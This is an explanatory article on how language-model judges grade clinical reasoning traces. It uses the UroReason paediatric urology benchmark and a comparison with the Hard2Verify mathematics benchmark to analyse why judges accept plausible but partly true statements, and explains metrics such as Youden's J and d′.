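# Why automatic judges accept plausible but partly true clinical reasoning

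## What does an automatic judge do when it checks clinical reasoning?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can take a patient's case, propose a diagnosis or a next step, and write out the reasons. Having physicians check those reasons is slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly use a second language model, usually called an LLM judge. The judge receives the case and the first model's reasoning and returns a verdict. On open-ended clinical cases, LLM judges tend to accept statements that physicians reject. How serious this problem is depends on details such as what the judge reads and which measure researchers use to score it.

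### Traces and segments

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the series of steps a model writes to support its answer. *Automating Expert-Level Medical Reasoning Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Xie and colleagues, 2025) includes a typical one. A 62-year-old patient who has spent a week in hospital after a stroke now has a fever, a purulent cough and a new consolidation (an area of lung filled with fluid or pus) on the chest X-ray. The question asks for the most likely microorganism. The trace, from Llama-3.3-70B, goes from the symptoms of pneumonia to a blood count that suggests bacteria, then to the hospital setting. Most of the trace is reasonable, but it ends at *Streptococcus pneumoniae*, and the expected answer was *Staphylococcus aureus*.

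Before a judge can grade a trace piece by piece, the trace has to be split into segments, which are called steps in mathematics. *Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering* (Kohli, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) splits traces at natural breaks in the model's punctuation. Its benchmark, UroReason, has 40 real cases from paediatric urology, whose traces yielded 305 segments, with 5 to 12 per case and an average of about 40 words each. The judge gives each segment a single verdict, although a segment of that length can contain several claims. For example, one UroReason segment contains three: the patient's pain is improving, a similar episode two years earlier went away without treatment, and the cause is therefore benign.

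*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) stresses that a model may generate its trace to justify an answer it has already produced. A judge that grades traces is therefore grading the text a clinician would read, which may differ from the computation that produced the answer.

### Why people grade the steps as well as the answer

Checking a final answer against a key takes little effort, and for a long time it was the normal way to test medical models. But a model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning, which is the starting point for the work on diagnosis in *VeriDx* (Cao and Chen, 2026). *MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows a chain of reasoning that reaches the correct diagnosis through an invented test result. The survey *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026) cites a model with 95% diagnostic accuracy whose logic was clinically incorrect 68% of the time.

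Reasoning matters even when the diagnosis is right, because the same reasoning can fail with another patient. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* gives the example of a medical student who has memorised that confused elderly patients usually have delirium. The student does well in exams but then fails with a patient whose confusion has a cause visible only on the heart tracing.

A model can also reason well and still choose the wrong answer. Of the twelve models that Zhou and colleagues tested, OpenAI's o3 chose the right option most often, 69% of the time. MedGemma-27B did so only 38% of the time, but medical experts rated its reasoning highest. Part of the gap comes from wrong answers that earn partial credit for sound early steps, and part may come from exam questions that had leaked into training data and raised the accuracy figures. Either way, checking answers against a key is a poor way to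 judge the reasoning. For an open-ended question about a real patient, such as "what should happen next?", there may be no key at all.

Clinicians don't have time to read traces. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), the researchers withheld the system's traces from primary care doctors, largely because the doctors could not have finished reading them before seeing the patient. On Zhou and colleagues' 500 questions, human assessment took 3,708 minutes on average, and a judge model took 311.

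### What the graders read and return

The most common grader is a general-purpose model with a set of instructions. In the clinical prompt that Kohli and colleagues used, the judge receives the case, the numbered steps of the reasoning trace, and a definition of a correct step as one that is clinically appropriate, supported by the case and logically consistent. It returns a brief rationale, followed by a list labeling each step CORRECT or INCORRECT. This is *reference-free evaluation* because the judge receives no correct answer or expert reasoning for comparison. Any knowledge of urology it uses has to come from its training.

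Some reference-free judges return a score instead of labels. Zhou and colleagues had one estimate how many reasoning steps a question requires, then count how many of those the trace supports. The score is the fraction of required steps that are supported, so the model is scoring the trace against its own estimate.

Developers train a *process reward model*, or PRM, specifically to score each step, whereas an outcome reward model gives one score to the whole output. Zheng and colleagues built their PRM from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, using 13,740 chains of medical reasoning. Half were correct, and half contained errors that the researchers planted and physicians reviewed. The PRM reads the question and the chain, and at the end of each step it returns a probability that the step is correct. A threshold of 0.5 turns that probability into a yes or a no.

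The meaning of that probability depends on the training labels. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for checking olympiad-level mathematics step by step, argues that PRMs measure only whether a step could still lead to the right final answer, which a false step can also do. This criticism doesn't apply to the PRM from Zheng and colleagues, whose labels mark errors directly, but it is worth checking whether it applies to other PRMs.

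Other judges are given a reference to compare with the trace. In the main method of Zhou and colleagues, medical experts first write out the reasoning that each question needs. The judge reads the question, the trace and one expert step, and answers whether the trace supports that step. The score is the share of expert steps that the trace supports. For the stroke patient, the experts wrote three steps: the fever and blood count suggest bacteria, the timing suggests hospital-acquired pneumonia, and *Staphylococcus aureus* is the most common culprit in early cases without a ventilator. The trace covers two of them, so it scores 2/3. It also describes a white-cell count of 8,900 as slightly elevated, although that is a normal adult value. This error doesn't lower the score, because the judge looks only for the experts' steps and doesn't assess the rest of the trace.

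A rubric works in a similar way. HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 benchmark of health conversations, uses criteria written by physicians, each of which can add or subtract up to 10 points. The judge reads the conversation and a single criterion and returns true or false. It is instructed to report whether the response meets the criterion, not whether the response is good (the Japanese adaptation, *JHealthBench-L* (2026), reproduces the instructions). This matters because some criteria describe faults, and a "true" on one of those subtracts points, as *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) explains.

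### What the judges are for

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, searched five databases for work published between January 2023 and February 2026 and found 134 studies in which a language model judged health-related output. Seven appeared in 2024, 81 in 2025, and 46 in the first two months of 2026. Of the 134 studies, 54 deal with clinical decision support (such as diagnosis, treatment and mental health), 28 with clinical documents, 24 with medical question answering, and 22 with communication and teaching. Only nine of the question-answering studies look mainly at the quality of clinical reasoning.

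Nearly all of these judges (132 of 134) rely on prompting. Only ten studies fine-tuned the judge and six let it look up outside evidence, so the weaknesses of the plain prompted judge matter most in current practice.

The most familiar use of an automatic judge is benchmarking. In *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), GPT-4.1 graded 3,474 of Google's AI Overviews on medical topics against 41,180 rubric criteria, with a separate request for each criterion. A panel of physicians would be unlikely to grade that many. Judges can also filter a system's output. The system generates several candidate traces, a process reward model (PRM) scores them, and the system keeps the highest-scoring one.

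A judge's verdicts can also be used to train a model. *FaithMed* (2026) describes a medical model that searches for evidence as it reasons. A judge scores each step against the rubric criteria that apply to it, such as whether the model appraised the evidence it retrieved. Training then rewards steps that score better than others taken in similar situations.

In the remaining use, the review queue, a judge reads every item and sends the doubtful ones to a clinician. Li and colleagues recommend starting there, with low-risk material such as documentation. Most of the evidence they found is retrospective, so the review queue is more a proposal than current hospital practice.

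In the 13 studies where Li and colleagues could compare agreement rates, the judges' agreement with experts ranged from 0.66 to 0.96, with a median of 0.83. Raw agreement can mislead, however, because it includes agreement that chance alone would produce. One team in the review reported agreement of 0.80 but a Cohen's kappa, which discounts chance agreement, of only 0.59 on the same data. The two figures differ like this when most cases receive the same rating.

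### Scoring the judge

Suppose physicians have labelled 100 segments and found 80 sound and 20 problematic. Three invented judges then grade the same segments.

| Judge | Sound segments accepted (of 80) | Problematic segments rejected (of 20) | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced F1 | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 80 | 0 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
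| Lenient | 76 | 8 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| Strict | 60 | 16 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.55 |

*Accuracy* is the share of all 100 verdicts that match the physicians'. The judge that accepts everything gets 80% and beats the strict judge, but only because most of the segments are sound. It could have given the same verdicts without reading the segments.

*Sensitivity* is the share of sound segments that the judge accepts, and *specificity* is the share of problematic segments that it rejects. "Positive" here means that the segment is sound, the reverse of its usual meaning in medical tests. The lenient judge has high sensitivity and low specificity, which we call *over-acceptance*. It accepted 12 of the 20 problematic segments.

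Two summary numbers combine sensitivity and specificity. *Balanced F1* is their harmonic mean, 2 × sensitivity × specificity ÷ (sensitivity + specificity), which is low if either one is low. *Youden's J* is sensitivity + specificity − 1. It is zero when the judge accepts problematic segments as often as sound ones, which means its verdicts carry no information about correctness.

*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) gives a good practical reason to prefer J. People often use a judge to compare two models, and the difference the judge measures is the true difference multiplied by J. If 80% of one model's segments are sound and 60% of another's, the true gap is 20 points. The lenient judge accepts 95% of sound segments and 60% of problematic ones, so it passes 88% of the first model's segments and 81% of the second's. The measured gap is only 7 points, which is 0.35 × 20.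 The judge that accepts everything would show no gap.

A middling balanced F1 doesn't prove that a judge can tell good segments from bad. A judge that tosses a coin has sensitivity and specificity of 0.5 each, so its balanced F1 is 0.5 even though its J is zero. A very low balanced F1 shows that a judge strongly favors one verdict. For example, a judge that accepts nine segments in ten at random has a balanced F1 of 0.18, and its J is also zero.

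Balanced F1 also differs from ordinary F1, which leaves out correct rejections. With sound segments as the positive class, the judge that accepts everything has an ordinary F1 of 0.89, and the strict judge has 0.83. Zheng and colleagues report another measure, PRMScore, which averages the ordinary F1 for correct steps with the ordinary F1 for erroneous ones. On the invented table, the judge that accepts everything would have a PRMScore of 0.44.

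### Deduction and abduction

A judge has to check different logical kinds of steps. In *deduction*, the conclusion must be true if the premises are. For example, if a drug's dose is 10 milligrams per kilogram and the child weighs 20 kilograms, the dose must be 200 milligrams.

*Abduction* means inferring the explanation that best fits incomplete evidence. The stroke patient has a fever, a purulent cough and a new consolidation after a week in hospital, and hospital-acquired pneumonia explains all of these findings better than the alternatives do. A physician would reasonably infer pneumonia but could still be wrong. A clot that has killed part of the lung can also cause fever and a new shadow on the X-ray, and another scan could change the diagnosis even though the original findings remain true.

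Kohli and colleagues observe that most benchmarks for checking reasoning step by step come from mathematics, where reasoning is usually deductive, while medical reasoning is often abductive. A single clinical trace can contain both kinds. The step from the X-ray to pneumonia is abductive, and the step from the patient's weight to the antibiotic dose is deductive.

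## What makes a clinical statement plausible but only partly true?

When a judge labels a clinical step CORRECT, it combines several judgements. A sentence in a reasoning trace can be plausible, grounded, true or safe to act on without being all four.

### Four properties of a clinical sentence

A statement is *plausible* if it fits what usually happens with similar patients. It is *grounded* if the facts of the case support it, either directly or through earlier steps that those facts support. It is *true* if it matches the patient's actual condition or, for a general claim, the medical facts. It is *safe to act on* if a clinician could rely on it without putting the patient at risk.

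In an invented case, a 70-year-old man has a fever and a cough that suggest pneumonia. He takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, and his record lists an allergy to penicillin.

The statement "He has been short of breath for two days" is plausible because pneumonia often causes breathlessness, but it isn't grounded because the case contains no record of it. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) counts a finding like this as an unsupported claim, however well it fits.

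"He is allergic to penicillin" is grounded because the allergy is in his record, but it could still be false. He may have had a rash as a child that a doctor blamed on penicillin but a virus actually caused.

"Ibuprofen would bring down his fever" is grounded and true. But it isn't safe to act on, because ibuprofen and warfarin together can cause serious bleeding.

Other combinations are possible. If the man has been short of breath, the model guessed correctly, and its sentence is true but ungrounded. The mistaken allergy entry is fairly safe to act on, since the doctor would choose another antibiotic. A rare disease can look implausible even when it is the right diagnosis and the case contains good evidence for it.

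A grounded sentence can be an inference rather than a restatement of the case. The diagnosis of pneumonia, for example, is an inference. Jiang and colleagues accept inferences that are clinically defensible and suitably qualified, judging them by what the evidence supported at the time rather than by the eventual diagnosis.

The rubric scores factual support, reasoning, uncertainty and safety separately, each from 1 to 5. It also has a flag for critical safety errors, which high scores elsewhere can't cancel. Nobody has yet tested whether two raters would agree, but the separate scores show how much a single CORRECT or INCORRECT label leaves out.

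### Ways to be partly true

A partly true statement contains something correct, which makes it easy to accept. What is wrong with the rest varies.

A clinical statement can be plausible but only partly true because it lacks a qualifier. A varicocele, for example, is a swelling of the veins that drain the testicle. *Varicocele in Children and Adolescents*, a guideline chapter from the European Association of Urology, reports that only 2–10% of varicoceles come with pain and that the link between the two is unclear. So "varicoceles can occasionally cause aching pain" is fine, but "varicoceles cause aching pain" is only partly true. A judge can't find this fault by checking only the words in the statement, because the fault is a missing word. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found that omissions are harder for judges to detect than wrong statements.

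The statement may leave the mechanism unspecified. One UroReason segment attributes a boy's testicular pain to "a benign vascular or mechanical cause rather than torsion or infection". This sounds like an explanation but names no particular cause. "Vascular or mechanical" doesn't separate the benign possibilities from torsion, an emergency in which the testicle twists (a mechanical cause) and cuts off its own blood supply (a vascular one).

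A clinical statement may be *overconfident*, giving the right diagnosis with too much certainty. Language models often introduce this error when they rewrite text. In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) had three models from 2025 summarise or simplify clinical documents containing phrases such as "possible pneumonia". With basic prompts, the models turned about two in five of the findings they kept into definite claims. That figure covers denials as well as hedges, since just over a third of the phrases in the benchmark are plain denials such as "no evidence of". Even when the prompt explicitly asked the models to preserve uncertainty, at best they kept the original level for 63% of the findings.

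A true fact may also be used to support a wrong recommendation. In "The pain has gone, so the boy needs no more scans," the observation is accurate, but the conclusion doesn't follow if the scans are meant to check something other than pain.

Finally, a statement may *hedge where the reader needs a commitment*. This kind of partial truth is hard to grade because good clinical writing also contains many hedges.

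### When a hedge is informative and when it is evasive

A hedge can be the most accurate part of a sentence. As Du and colleagues point out, the next doctor to read "possible pneumonia" learns that the evidence is incomplete and that the patient may need more imaging. A definite diagnosis may lead straight to treatment, so deleting the word "possible" can change the patient's care.

Clinicians care enough about hedging words to edit them. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, compared AI-drafted notes with the versions that clinicians signed, using 62,811 pairs of note sections. In the reworded passages alone, 4,803 sections gained hedging where there had been none, and 3,135 lost all of it. Some of this difference is probably due to length, because the reworded passages were longer. By a rough calculation from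 the paper's averages, hedges barely rose, from 2.9 to 3.0 per hundred words. The individual substitutions are better evidence. The most common was from "likely" to "possibly", made 71 times, and the reverse wasn't among the ten most common.

So a judge can't simply penalise hedges. It has to work out whether a hedge reports real uncertainty or evades the question, and the wording may not settle that. Suppose a teenage boy has sudden, severe testicular pain. Compare two pieces of advice:

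- "Torsion is possible, so a surgeon should see him now."
- "Torsion is possible, so consider a urology review if the pain persists."

Both contain the same hedge about the diagnosis, which is justified because nobody can be sure yet. But a twisted testicle can die within hours, so the boy's doctor has to decide immediately what to do, and the advice to "consider" a review "if the pain persists" avoids that decision.

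Jiang and colleagues build a similar distinction into their scale for uncertainty. False certainty gets the lowest score, 1. A generic hedge, such as telling the reader to consult a doctor, gets 2. A response earns 3 if it names the source of the uncertainty, for example by saying that it can't exclude a condition without a chest X-ray. To get the top score, a response must separate what is established from what is probable, possible or unresolved, and give a next step where one would help. For advice on urgent care, the top score also requires that hedging not weaken the advice.

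What a good hedge should contain also depends on why the matter is uncertain. Physicians who labelled HealthBench conversations distinguished uncertainty caused by missing information from genuine medical ambiguity, and *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) uses that distinction in its analysis. If a test or a question to the patient would settle the matter, the hedge should name it. If medicine has no settled answer, saying so is accurate, but the patient still needs a plan.

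### How physicians labelled the UroReason segments

Kohli and colleagues had two physicians label the traces in UroReason: a senior paediatric urologist with more than 25 years of experience and a junior physician from the same clinical setting. They were to read each segment as if a fellow clinician had written it, with the full case and the earlier reasoning in view, and decide whether it was clinically appropriate, supported by the case and safe to trust. They had instructions not to reward a segment just for sounding fluent or plausible, and to comment briefly on every segment they didn't mark as correct.

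| Label | When to use it | Segments (of 305) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Appropriate, supported by the case, and not missing a qualification that would change its meaning | 160 |
| Incorrect | Clinically wrong, in conflict with the case, a misreading of a finding, an inappropriate next step, or likely to mislead a decision | 74 |
| Uncertain | Not clearly false, but incomplete, vague, overconfident, hedged, poorly justified or only partly true | 71 |

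The label "uncertain" is a little confusing because it describes the segment, not the physician, who may be quite sure that the segment is vague. The label also covers both overconfident and evasive segments, which have opposite faults. The paper's main text lists hedged and partly true segments as separate labels, but its counts combine them, so readers can't tell how many of the 71 were hedged.

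*MedFact* (2025), a Chinese dataset for checking medical claims against evidence, separates claims that the evidence partly supports from claims that it doesn't settle. UroReason could put both in the same group. In one *MedFact* example, the claim gives the normal range for a liver enzyme, and the evidence describes the enzyme but doesn't include the range. The correct label is "uncertain", but language models tend to choose "partially supported".

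For scoring, Kohli and colleagues merge the incorrect and uncertain segments into one group of 145 problematic segments, 48% of the total. They do this because they want the benchmark to identify segments that a reader can trust without review, and a partly true or inconclusive segment can still mislead that reader by omitting a finding, overstating one or supporting the wrong action.

The merger also avoids a distinction that would be hard to make. Physicians were to use "incorrect" for anything that could mislead a decision, and many vague or overconfident segments could do that, so two careful physicians might easily label the same segment differently. The paper doesn't report how often its two physicians agreed, either on the three labels or after the merger.

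### From accurate observations to the wrong advice

One UroReason case shows how these faults build up within a single trace. A boy comes for follow-up after an episode of testicular pain. He has a mild left varicocele, confirmed by ultrasound, and meatal stenosis, a narrowing of the opening through which urine leaves the penis. The model had to recommend the next step and justify it. Its trace has nine segments, numbered 2 to 10 because the case itself is segment 1.

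Segment 2 of the trace describes pain that began in early October, lasted about a week and a half and gradually faded, which fits a condition that goes away by itself. The physician marked it as correct. Segment 3 adds that the boy had a similar episode two years earlier, then draws the conclusion about "a benign vascular or mechanical cause". The physician marked this segment as problematic because the explanation was underspecified.

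The physician accepted the statement in segment 4 that varicoceles can occasionally cause a dull ache, especially after long periods of standing. The physician also accepted the reasoning in segment 5 that an emergency is unlikely because the boy has had no fever, painful urination, blood in his urine or sudden severe pain.

According to segment 6 of the model's output, the narrowed opening isn't directly related to the testicular pain, although it might affect the flow of urine. The physician marked this as problematic because the explanation of the mechanism was incomplete. Even if the narrowing is unrelated to the pain, it may need attention in its own right, and the segment makes it easy to dismiss.

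The model's diagnosis in segment 7 is mild discomfort from the varicocele that will resolve without treatment. This is more definite than the EAU chapter would support, because the link between varicoceles and pain is unclear. The physician rejected segment 8, which recommends reassurance and periodic monitoring. Segment 9 contains advice to document the narrowing and investigate only if the boy develops trouble urinating.

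According to segment 10, the boy needs no further imaging or referral to a surgeon. The physician marked this as incorrect because the boy needs a yearly ultrasound to track the volume of the testis. The physician's plan also included assessing the boy's urine stream, keeping a diary of when he urinates, and possibly operating to widen the opening.

The model's conclusion sounds reasonable because the observations before it are mostly accurate. The boy has already had an ultrasound, the pain has gone and nothing suggests an emergency. But those facts bear only on whether he needs urgent care. The reason for more imaging is that a varicocele can affect the growth of the testis, often without symptoms. The EAU chapter reports that the left testis loses volume in 70% of patients with grade II or III varicoceles, and the harm increases with time. The absence of pain is therefore weak evidence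 that the testis is growing normally, and none of the nine segments discusses its size. "Periodic monitoring" in segment 8 might have covered this, but the segment doesn't specify what to monitor, and segment 10 rules out the obvious way to monitor growth.

The guidelines give good support to the physician on the need for follow-up. The EAU strongly recommends ultrasound to measure testicular volume. It also recommends offering surgery if one testis stays smaller than the other by more than 2 millilitres or 20%, which doctors should confirm at two visits six months apart. An Italian guideline, *Management of andrological disorders from childhood and adolescence to transition age*, adds that a physical examination can miss a small testis.

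The evidence for a yearly ultrasound is weaker. The EAU chapter doesn't set an annual interval. The review *Management and Treatment of Varicocele in Children and Adolescents* reports that American societies advise follow-up at least once a year but reserve Doppler ultrasound for cases where the examination is inconclusive. But Baishya, Dhawan and colleagues (2011), in *Testicular volume in adolescent varicocele*, prefer ultrasound for routine annual checks because it records changes in growth accurately. A yearly scan seems to be sensible practice, though not a universal rule, and ruling out all further imaging is much harder to defend.

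The label on segment 9 is more puzzling because Kohli and colleagues describe the segment as correct but incomplete, although their instructions say that a segment missing an important qualification shouldn't count as correct. The segment would also delay the urinary assessment that the physician wanted as part of the next step. So even in the paper's showcase example, whether an omission is acceptable or harmful depends on the physician's judgement.

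### Is a thin explanation an error?

Segment 3 gives accurate facts about the pain, but the physician complained that the explanation didn't say enough. A reader could reasonably call this a weakness in the writing rather than a clinical error, and object to the whole scoring scheme on that basis. If many of the 71 uncertain segments are similar, a judge that accepts them may be making a smaller mistake than its score suggests.

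Kohli and colleagues answer that the benchmark tests whether a segment can go without review, and a vague segment can't. The case partly supports them. The phrase "benign vascular or mechanical cause" would harm nobody on its own, but it makes the reassurance in segment 8 look better justified than it is. How persuasive their answer is depends on what the judge is for. Strictness makes sense if no clinician will read the trace afterwards. In a review queue, the same standard would send almost half of these segments back to a physician, some of which would need only a clearer sentence.

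The physicians and the judges also had different instructions. The physicians had explicit guidance to flag vague, hedged and partly true segments, but the judges' prompt gave only a short definition of a correct step and didn't mention vagueness, hedging or missing qualifications. A judge could reasonably follow that prompt and still accept segments that the physicians had labelled uncertain.

But this can explain only part of the over-acceptance. A judge that rejected all 74 incorrect segments and accepted all 71 uncertain ones would have a specificity of 74/145, or 0.51. All eight judges that Kohli and colleagues tested on these cases scored lower, so each must have accepted some segments that the physicians had marked as incorrect.

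## How do judges score on clinical reasoning compared with mathematics?

All eight judges were worse at telling good reasoning from bad on the clinical cases than on proofs from Hard2Verify, the olympiad mathematics benchmark. Kohli and colleagues added the mathematics test because a judge that rejects fewer than half of the problematic clinical segments could be bad at medicine, or bad at checking any kind of reasoning. The two tests also differ in their prompts, labels and authors, so it's hard to tell how much of the difference comes from medicine.

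### How mathematicians labelled the proofs

Hard2Verify uses 80 problems from recent competitions such as the International Mathematical Olympiad and the Putnam. Pandit and colleagues had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write step-by-step solutions and kept 200 of them, containing 1,860 steps. The 52 annotators, most with a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field, could consult the official solutions. Grading one solution took 90 minutes on average, and three rounds of review followed. The annotators marked 1,080 steps as correct and 780 as incorrect.

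To count as correct, a step had to be justified as well as true. If a proof splits into cases and forgets one, the step that draws the conclusion is incorrect. The annotators also rejected every step that depended on an earlier mistake, even if its own working was fine. In an example from their instructions, step 1 claims that 1 + 1 = 3 and step 2 adds 5 to get 8, so both steps are wrong.

Hard2Verify also contains partly true steps, and it counts them as errors, much as UroReason does with vague or overconfident segments.

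### Eight judges, two subjects

Kohli and colleagues sampled 100 of the 200 solutions, which contained 916 steps, and compared the results with those for the 305 clinical segments. They ran four of the judges themselves, all open-weight models that anyone can download, and used the other four through an online service. Each judge graded each trace once, with randomness switched off.

| Judge | Maths sensitivity | Maths specificity | Maths J | Clinical sensitivity | Clinical specificity | Clinical J |
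|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.563 | 0.857 | 0.420 | 0.819 | 0.434 | 0.253 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.972 | 0.456 | 0.428 | 0.900 | 0.407 | 0.307 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.748 | 0.700 | 0.448 | 0.931 | 0.283 | 0.214 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.974 | 0.365 | 0.339 | 0.988 | 0.228 | 0.216 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.964 | 0.530 | 0.494 | 0.950 | 0.207 | 0.157 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.989 | 0.222 | 0.211 | 0.975 | 0.152 | 0.127 |
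| gpt-oss-20B | 0.913 | 0.535 | 0.448 | 0.975 | 0.103 | 0.078 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.970 | 0.306 | 0.276 | 0.956 | 0.041 | −0.003 |

The sensitivity and specificity figures come from Kohli and colleagues' results table, and J follows from them by arithmetic. (Their introduction puts the highest clinical specificity at 0.41, which overlooks GPT-5.4-mini.)

The judges' specificity on clinical reasoning, meaning the share of problematic segments they reject, ranges from 0.041 to 0.434. GPT-5.4-mini rejected 63 of the 145 problematic segments, and Qwen3-30B rejected 6. Qwen3-30B also rejected 7 of the 160 sound segments, so a physician who reviewed only its rejections would have found more sound segments than problematic ones.

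The mathematics scores aren't impressive either. Four of the eight judges accepted more than half of the wrong steps. GPT-5.4-mini caught 86% of the wrong steps but rejected 44% of the sound ones. The eight judges' average specificity was 0.50 in mathematics and 0.23 on the clinical cases.

A judge's mathematics score was a poor guide to its clinical score, so a hospital that chose its judge from a mathematics leaderboard could easily choose badly. The judge with the highest J in mathematics, gpt-oss-120B, came fifth on the clinical cases. DeepSeek V4 Flash had the best balanced F1 in mathematics, 0.724, but only 0.434 on UroReason.

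### More lenient, or less able to tell?

Lower specificity has two possible causes. The judge may accept clinical statements more readily, in which case a stricter threshold would help. Or it may be worse at telling sound segments from problematic ones, in which case a stricter threshold would mostly make it reject more sound segments.

All eight judges score lower on clinical reasoning than on mathematics by Youden's J, which a judge can't raise just by being lenient. The average J falls from 0.38 in mathematics to 0.17 on the clinical cases. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 it falls from 0.428 to 0.307, and for Qwen3-30B from 0.276 to about zero. At these clinical values, if two clinical models truly differed by 20 points in the share of sound segments, Sonnet 4.6 would show a gap of about 6 points and Qwen3-30B would show none.

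But J can also fall when only the judge's acceptance threshold changes. A judge that accepts everything has a J of zero, even if it could have detected many errors with a stricter threshold. Sensitivity and specificity are therefore worth looking at separately.

Four judges (Sonnet 4.6, gpt-oss-120B, Qwen3-30B and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite) have both lower sensitivity and lower specificity on the clinical cases than on mathematics. A change of threshold can't lower both, since it raises one as it lowers the other. But only Sonnet's loss of sensitivity is large. The other three lost about one point each, which could be chance.

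The remaining four judges did become more lenient, as their higher sensitivity shows. GPT-5.4-mini changed most, from very strict with proofs to fairly lenient with urology. For these judges, a measure from signal detection theory called d′ (pronounced "d-prime") is more useful than J. It assumes that a judge gives each segment an internal score and that the scores for sound and problematic segments form two bell curves of equal width. The distance between the curves is d′, which stays the same when the judge's threshold for accepting a segment moves.

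The value of d′, calculated from the table, also falls for every judge. It drops from 1.23 to 0.75 for GPT-5.4-mini and from 1.45 to 0.70 for gpt-oss-20B, but only from 1.60 to 1.51 for Gemma 4. Gemma's lower clinical specificity therefore comes almost entirely from leniency, while most of the other judges also seem to be worse at telling good clinical reasoning from bad. The bell curves are an assumption that can't be checked from one pair of figures per judge.

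The smallest drops in J are also statistically uncertain. If we assume that all segments are independent and that the mathematics sample has the same share of wrong steps as the full benchmark, the drops for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (0.08), Sonnet 4.6 (0.12) and Gemma 4 (0.12) only just exceed their 95% margins of error, which are roughly 0.08, 0.11 and 0.09. Segments from the same trace aren't independent, so the true margins are wider. The drops of about 0.3 or more for Qwen3-30B and the two gpt-oss models are much too large to be sampling noise.

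### The two prompts set different standards

Kohli and colleagues took their mathematics prompt almost word for word from Hard2Verify. That prompt defines a correct step as one where "all of the content is correct" and consistent with everything before it. In the clinical prompt, a correct step is "clinically appropriate", supported by the case and logically consistent, which is an easier standard to meet. For example, "periodic monitoring" is an appropriate recommendation for a varicocele, even if it leaves out what to monitor. The clinical prompt also doesn't cover hedges or partial truth, although the physicians had instructions to flag both.

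The mathematics prompt also makes the judge write out its reasoning for each step before giving any verdicts, while the clinical prompt asks for only one brief explanation of the whole trace. This could matter because judges catch more errors when they reason more. Pandit and colleagues raised gpt-oss-120B's balanced F1 on Hard2Verify from 61 to 75 (out of 100) just by changing its reasoning setting from low to high. Models that reason privately before they answer may check every clinical step anyway, so the shorter explanation probably matters less for them.

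Finally, the mathematics prompt includes a rule that a step based on an error is itself an error, and the clinical prompt does not. Wrong steps in Hard2Verify come in runs, almost four per solution on average, so a judge that catches the first mistake can correctly reject several more steps by following the rule. A judge that misses the first mistake will probably accept the steps built on it too. The rule therefore helps good judges and hurts poor ones, and its effect on the average score is unclear.

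Evidence is mixed on how much the wording of a prompt changes a judge's score. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026), a study of judges that check mathematics step by step, reports that prompts tuned for one benchmark work poorly on another. Two other studies suggest that the effect is modest. In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) replaced the Hard2Verify prompt with a much more elaborate one, and GPT-5.4's balanced F1 fell only from 85.3 to 83.9. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) tried three sets of instructions on judges of health-record tasks, and a measure equivalent to J changed by at most 0.10.

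A change of 0.10 would account for most of Sonnet 4.6's drop but less than a third of gpt-oss-120B's. However, those studies mainly varied how the judge should do the same job, while Kohli and colleagues' two prompts differ in what counts as correct, which could have a larger effect. Rerunning the clinical cases with a definition as strict as the mathematical one would take little effort and would directly show how much this difference matters.

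### How much depends on the "uncertain" segments?

A judge that accepted all 71 uncertain segments would have a specificity of only 0.51, even if it rejected all 74 incorrect ones. So part of the low clinical scores may come from segments that a judge could reasonably accept under its prompt. Kohli and colleagues don't report how often each judge accepted segments with each label, but the totals limit what those rates could be.

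The most favourable assumption is that every correct rejection fell on a segment marked incorrect. GPT-5.4-mini would then have rejected 63 of the 74 incorrect segments and accepted only 11 clear errors. The table below shows the same calculation for every judge, along with the J each would have if the uncertain segments were left out.

| Judge | Problematic segments rejected (of 145) | Fewest "incorrect" segments it can have accepted (of 74) | Highest possible clinical J without uncertain segments | Maths J |
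|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 63 | 11 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59 | 15 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 41 | 33 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 33 | 41 | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 30 | 44 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 22 | 52 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 15 | 59 | 0.18 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3-30B | 6 | 68 | 0.04 | 0.28 |

Even in this best case, three judges (the two gpt-oss models and Qwen3-30B) score lower on clinical reasoning than on mathematics. They accepted more than half of the segments that physicians had called incorrect, and those are errors however the uncertain label is interpreted. For the other five judges, the gap could disappear or reverse.

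The best case is unlikely, because it requires a judge never to reject an uncertain segment. A more moderate guess is that judges reject incorrect segments twice as often as uncertain ones. Sonnet 4.6 would then have a clinical J of 0.44 on the clear errors, about the same as in mathematics. The other seven would still do worse than in mathematics, though GPT-5.4-mini would come close, at 0.39.

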